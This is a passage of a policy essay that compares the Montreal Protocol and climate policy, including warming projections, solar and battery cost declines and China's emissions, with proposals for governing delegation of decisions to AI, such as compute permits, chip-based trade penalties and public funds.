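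The treaty has survived at least one serious violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. No government had reported the violation. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

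But many of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not harm ozone. Governments agreed to reduce those as well in 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty.

### Projected warming since 2015

Climate policy has no success as clear as this, but the outlook has improved. Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* compares the group's projections over time. In 2015 the group expected the policies then in force to lead to 3.6 °C of warming by 2100, and by 2021 it expected 2.7 °C. The difference corresponds to roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 46 years of emissions at the current rate.

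The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a similar comparison in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. UNEP put the outlook before the Paris Agreement at about 4 °C of warming, according to Kizhakedath's *UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and the latest from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

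| UNEP's projection of warming this century | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 3.1 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Countries fully carry out their plans for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6–2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 2.6 °C |
| They also meet their net-zero targets | | | 2.1 °C |

The second row got worse in 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, a UNEP co-author explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Even in UNEP's most ambitious pathway, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 would then require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and nobody knows whether people can do that.

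Small changes in these numbers mean little. PBL attributes 0.1 °C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes this year's rise in its estimate, from 2.6 to 2.7 °C, mostly to updated data. Its range for current policies is 2.2 to 3.4 °C. The drop of nearly 1 °C before 2021 is too large to dismiss this way, but part of it may reflect early forecasts that overestimated how much coal people would burn without new policies.

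### How solar power and batteries became cheap

Much of the improvement depends on technology that was prohibitively expensive when governments first heard the warnings. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. Battery pack prices fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $108 in 2025, according to the research company BloombergNEF.

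Solar panels get roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in that total, the price is about 11 per cent of what it was. The price falls as manufacturers learn to waste less material, build larger factories and find better designs.

Early buyers pay the most, and later buyers everywhere benefit. This is also an externality, but a beneficial one, and governments had the usual reason to let someone else pay for it, though a few paid anyway. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years and charged the cost to other customers. Chinese manufacturers, with cheap loans and help from local governments, built large factories to supply Germany and its neighbours, and China later became the biggest market. Makers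 of phones and laptops paid for much of the early progress in batteries before governments began subsidising electric cars.

Helping the climate was only one reason for all this. German politicians also wanted jobs and an alternative to nuclear power, and Chinese officials wanted export industries and less dependence on imported oil. They still lowered the cost of cutting emissions (*c* in the ten-country model) for everyone.

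Since 2015, clean power capacity has grown three times as fast as most forecasters had assumed, according to Geekweek Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026).

### China's emissions in 2026

China shows how much cheap technology can lower emissions in a country that never accepted a binding limit on them. Its carbon dioxide emissions were 3.1 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Myllyvirta, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, 2026). They have been flat or falling since March 2024, and coal provided less than half of China's electricity in the first half of 2026 for the first time (dpa-AFX, *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*, 2026).

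Some of the recent fall in China's emissions is due to bad luck. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut its oil supplies, and a slump in construction has probably reduced its output of steel and cement. Lauri Myllyvirta, the analyst behind the figures, said in Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026) that he expects oil use to rebound if prices fall. But he thinks China's oil consumption had very probably peaked before the crisis, and that the shock sped up a shift to electric vehicles already under way.

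China's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 0.5 per cent over the first nine months of this year, partly because of a war, but that is too little to establish that its emissions have peaked. UNEP's preliminary figures show that China's total greenhouse gas emissions rose in 2025. The country is still building coal plants, though it seems to run them for fewer hours.

### Treaty, national policy or technology

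Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute, which helps to run Climate Action Tracker, gives the Paris Agreement much of the credit for the lower projections. "Our analysis shows that the Paris Agreement works", he said (Climate Action Tracker, *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*). The institute says the agreement led to national reforms that probably would not have happened otherwise (NewClimate Institute, *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*).

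The evidence for this is mainly that the projections fell after governments signed the agreement. Solar power was already getting cheaper before 2015, so some of the fall would have happened without the agreement. Neither the agreement nor cheaper technology can be the whole explanation, because progress has stalled since 2021 even though the agreement stayed in force and solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper.

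Governments' own policies changed more. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress in some countries has offset backsliding in others, and singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for reversing their policies. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion (UNEP's summary, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026)).

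National policy probably deserves the most credit, especially the subsidies that made clean technology cheap. Without that technology, many later policies would have cost more than voters would accept. The Paris Agreement probably helped by giving governments a common direction and a reason to publish net-zero targets, but nobody has measured its separate effect well.

Governments helped bring this about by paying for solar panels when they were a poor bargain, but they were also lucky that silicon turned out to be a material manufacturers could keep making cheaper. Bostrom's "worse global warming" includes a world where clean energy stays hard to develop, and the same governments probably wouldn't have made comparable cuts there. They have changed how hot the planet is likely to get, but they can't yet choose a temperature and reliably stop there, as collective control would require. On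 ozone, they chose a goal, met most of their deadlines and corrected a violation along the way.

### How AI delegation compares

Four features help to explain why governments did better on ozone than on climate. AI delegation shares some of them.

| | CFCs | Fossil fuels | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A small number of chemical companies | Many companies and states | A few for chips and leading models, but millions of users |
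| Harmless substitute | Chemists found one within years | Cheap for electricity and cars, harder for much of industry | Human work or close supervision, often slower and dearer |
| Remedy | Stop making CFCs | Bring net carbon dioxide emissions to zero | Unclear which decisions people must keep |
| Checking | Production records and air samples | Fuel records | Possible for computing power, hard for decisions |

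AI looks most like CFCs in its supply, which is concentrated in a few companies and countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. In a 2025 dataset from the research group Epoch AI, which covered only a minority of the world's total, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The leading models also come from a few companies.

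Large data centres are hard to hide and need local permission. According to an essay in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of possible data centre investment in the United States. Second Thoughts points out that such obstruction can slow AI, whereas in the case of climate change it now mostly holds up clean energy projects.

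But an AI model is easier to copy than a refrigerant. Factories that used CFCs needed fresh supplies, so shutting down production eventually ended their use. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the developer. AI is also the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them more like oil producers than DuPont.

AI delegation may differ most in what can replace it. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power became cheaper than coal. The harmless alternative to delegation is often a person, or an AI system whose work a person checks. The ten-firm model shows roughly how good that alternative would have to be. Each unit of delegation gains a firm 10 and does 5 of harm in total, of which the firm itself bears 0.5. If a supervised version did no harm, a firm would choose it voluntarily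 only if it gained the firm at least 9.5. The ten firms as a group would be better off with it if it gained more than 5. Between 5 and 9.5, they would need a rule or a charge to make them switch.

Solar panels improved relative to coal as people used them more, but human supervision could become less worthwhile as AI gets faster, because the person would cause a larger share of the delay. Better tools might offset some of this, for example by showing a loan officer the three facts that decided a case instead of a hundred pages. People may also continue to prefer human judges or teachers, and in those fields human workers wouldn't have to compete with AI on cost.

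In May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak freely about AI, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that advice on climate change is easy to give, because people just have to stop burning carbon. For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do." He was mainly worried about AI systems becoming more intelligent than people and taking control, which is a different problem from delegation.

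His contrast partly applies to delegation too. A government can require a human judge or forbid fully automated dismissals, but nobody knows how many such rules it would take to preserve people's influence. Still, having a clear remedy helped the climate less than Hinton's remark might suggest. In 1990 scientists could tell governments how much emissions had to fall, but emissions rose anyway. The ozone negotiators knew what to ban before they knew exactly what would replace it.

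Checking compliance would be easiest for computing power, or "compute". Joel Christoph notes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already measure and bill for it by the hour. But chips can still go missing, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Counting chips also reveals little about delegation to AI, and no measurement comparable to an air sample would show that an official has stopped reading the recommendations he signs.

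### Proposals borrowed from ozone and climate policy

Christoph proposes a market in computing permits, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits for it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and money from selling the permits could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

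The carbon market is a reasonable model, though its effect is easy to exaggerate. Christoph notes that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. Many other things also reduced them, including renewable energy subsidies and weak growth. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market lowered the EU's total emissions by about 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016, when permits were cheap.

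Compute permits would have two problems that carbon permits do not. The first comes from the discount for safety. If a developer with strong safeguards needs only half a permit per unit of training, then 1,000 permits allow 2,000 units once every developer qualifies, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes the whole cap to train this year would take less than a twentieth of it in three years. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2029 will cause about as much warming as one emitted in 2026. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split up training runs to stay below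 the threshold. Like the AI companies' pauses in 2026, his permits would restrain AI development rather than delegation to AI.

Other proposals would copy the Montreal Protocol's trade measures by penalizing countries that leave an AI treaty. If a country left, members could deny it access to their markets or chips. The penalty would have to be larger than for an ordinary climate treaty, because an AI holdout also takes business from its rivals. In the ten-firm model, a firm gains about 28 by breaking the agreement, compared with 10 without rivalry, so the penalty would have to be nearly three times as large.

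Chips seem to offer the most leverage, since so few countries can make them. But the United States would have to take part, and it has recently been leaving agreements instead of enforcing them. It already restricts chip exports to China without any treaty, which gives China a strong reason to develop its own supply. Members of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to bring countries in, and lifted them for any country that joined. Export controls that stay in place whatever China agrees to give it no incentive to join.

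Some advocates want laws that forbid releasing an AI system above a set level of ability unless the developer meets extra conditions. A measurable limit is easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. The list of banned gases provided such a limit for protecting ozone, but a test of AI ability goes out of date much faster than that list.

For that reason, the Montreal Protocol's voting rule may be the most useful part to copy. Governments could agree on a modest limit first and let a qualified majority update it within months as evidence came in. This would require more trust than the ozone negotiators asked for, because governments would be letting the majority make decisions about a technology they consider vital to their security.

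The Montreal Protocol's fund also has a possible counterpart for AI. The essay in Resources suggests taxing AI use or changing capital gains tax to finance a permanent public fund like those in Norway and Alaska. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. The money could compensate people who lose their jobs, and some could go to poorer countries in return for accepting limits. But the Montreal fund paid countries to stop using CFCs, while a fund that only distributes AI profits gives its recipients a reason to want more delegation.

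The solar subsidies suggest a less ambitious approach that needs no treaty. Governments buy a lot of software, so they could pay extra for systems that leave important decisions to people and make supervision quick. If those systems got cheaper as more offices used them, private firms might adopt them without being told to. Cheaper systems would not help where people can't decide fast enough, such as in high-speed trading or air defence.
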